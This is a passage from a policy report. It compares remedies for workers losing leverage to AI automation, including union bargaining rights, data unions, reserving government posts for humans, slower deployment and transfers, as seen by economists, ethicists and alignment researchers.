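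Unions can use those years to bargain over automation, as Hollywood's writers did. The National AI Charter Act, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, would require AI companies to recognize unions, bargain with them and give a union representative a seat on the board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework would mostly strengthen people who work at AI companies, who already have good outside options. A bookkeeper whose employer buys an AI system would get no new right to bargain over it. Because the framework doesn't define "AI company", it is also unclear whether data labelers employed through contractors would benefit.

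Data workers want pay for waiting time, protection for organizers, and clients to be held responsible for their contractors, all of which would raise their leverage now. The new platform-work treaty covers some of this. Faivre and Cen report that artists and writers whose work trains AI are also seeking leverage by forming data unions, which would license their work collectively. Both groups can withhold something developers need. But developers have already copied a great deal of creative work, and an American court has ruled that training on books was fair use, so writers may be able to bargain only over future work.

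Governments could also reserve some posts for people. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, point out that American public law already assumes human decision-makers when it requires officials to give reasons or courts to review them. An official who only signs what the AI recommends would satisfy a rule reserving the post for a person, but would be no check on the government. The posts that matter most for leverage are those whose holders can refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers, police officers, judges and election staff. The main drawback is that a country with human soldiers might lose a war to one without them, so reserving military posts for people would probably require an international agreement.

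Finally, governments could slow the spread of AI. In Korinek and Suh's model, a government that does this to keep wages growing eventually gives up almost everything the economy could have produced. Akin reports that voters favored limits on data centers in 52 of 53 local measures in the November 2026 elections. These voters were mostly worried about bills and land rather than wages, but a shortage of data centers makes computing power more expensive, which in Restrepo's model raises the ceiling that machines put on wages. But the limits might just move data centers abroad. Kulveit and colleagues add that if cautious countries fall behind, the strongest economies will be those where people have the least influence, so they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps.

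### What each group expects

The table gives a typical view from each literature. Entries that begin with "Inferred" follow from a group's causal account, but no author named here states them.

| Remedy | Economists | Ethicists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers and basic income | *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*: can leave every worker better off | Inferred: help people refuse bad jobs, but leave employers' power intact | Kulveit and colleagues: protect income, but give the state leverage over citizens |
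| Taxes on automation or AI use | *The AI Layoff Trap*: a tax on each automated task corrects firms' incentives | Inferred: useful if the money reaches the workers who bear the harm | Kulveit and colleagues: can pay for human participation, as a stopgap |
| Wider ownership of capital | Trammell and Patel: spreads income and power, if countries coordinate | Inferred: helps workers if owners get a say over pay and conditions | Millidge: makes people rich without keeping them in control |
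| Steering AI toward helping workers | Brynjolfsson: keeps workers necessary, so they can claim a share | Inferred: works only if workers can bargain for the gains | Inferred: delays the loss until replacement becomes much cheaper |
| Bargaining rights | Acemoglu and Johnson, in Irwin and colleagues: necessary for workers to share in progress | Williams and colleagues: raise pay if workers organize across borders | Kulveit and colleagues: lose force once AI can replace the members |
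| People in key government posts | Inferred from Acemoglu and Robinson: keeps repression expensive | Inferred: gives people an official who can answer for a decision | Kulveit and colleagues: slows the loss of influence, at some cost in efficiency |
| Slower deployment | Korinek and Suh: sustains wages, at a growing cost in output | Inferred: gives workers time to organize, but doesn't improve present conditions | Kulveit and colleagues: works poorly unless other countries join |

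Economists, ethicists and alignment researchers all have reason to support bargaining rights over automation and an end to tax rules that favor machines over workers. Both policies raise workers' pay or security now and keep more people's work necessary for longer. Economists who believe labor markets are already competitive would support bargaining rights less, because a union that pushes wages above the cost of a machine may speed up its members' replacement. All three groups can also support transfers as a minimum, since each expects some people to lose wages that no other remedy will restore.

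Other remedies advance one aim but set back another. Sanders's fund would shift power from AI companies to a government that would also be paying its citizens, creating the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The fund's payments would grow with the companies' profits, so voters might become less willing to limit automation. Slower deployment protects the leverage of people who still have jobs but leaves less output to share with those who don't. It could also cause data workers to lose their jobs.

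Transfers also stop at the border. Sanders would pay everyone in the United States, including people who never lost a job to AI, but not the labelers in Nairobi who helped build the companies' products. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries will matter even more after full automation, because poor countries will no longer be able to catch up by using cheap labor. But they call hoping for it "even more utopian" than hoping for a global capital tax. A token tax collected in Kenya would raise some money, but only in proportion to what Kenyans spend on AI.
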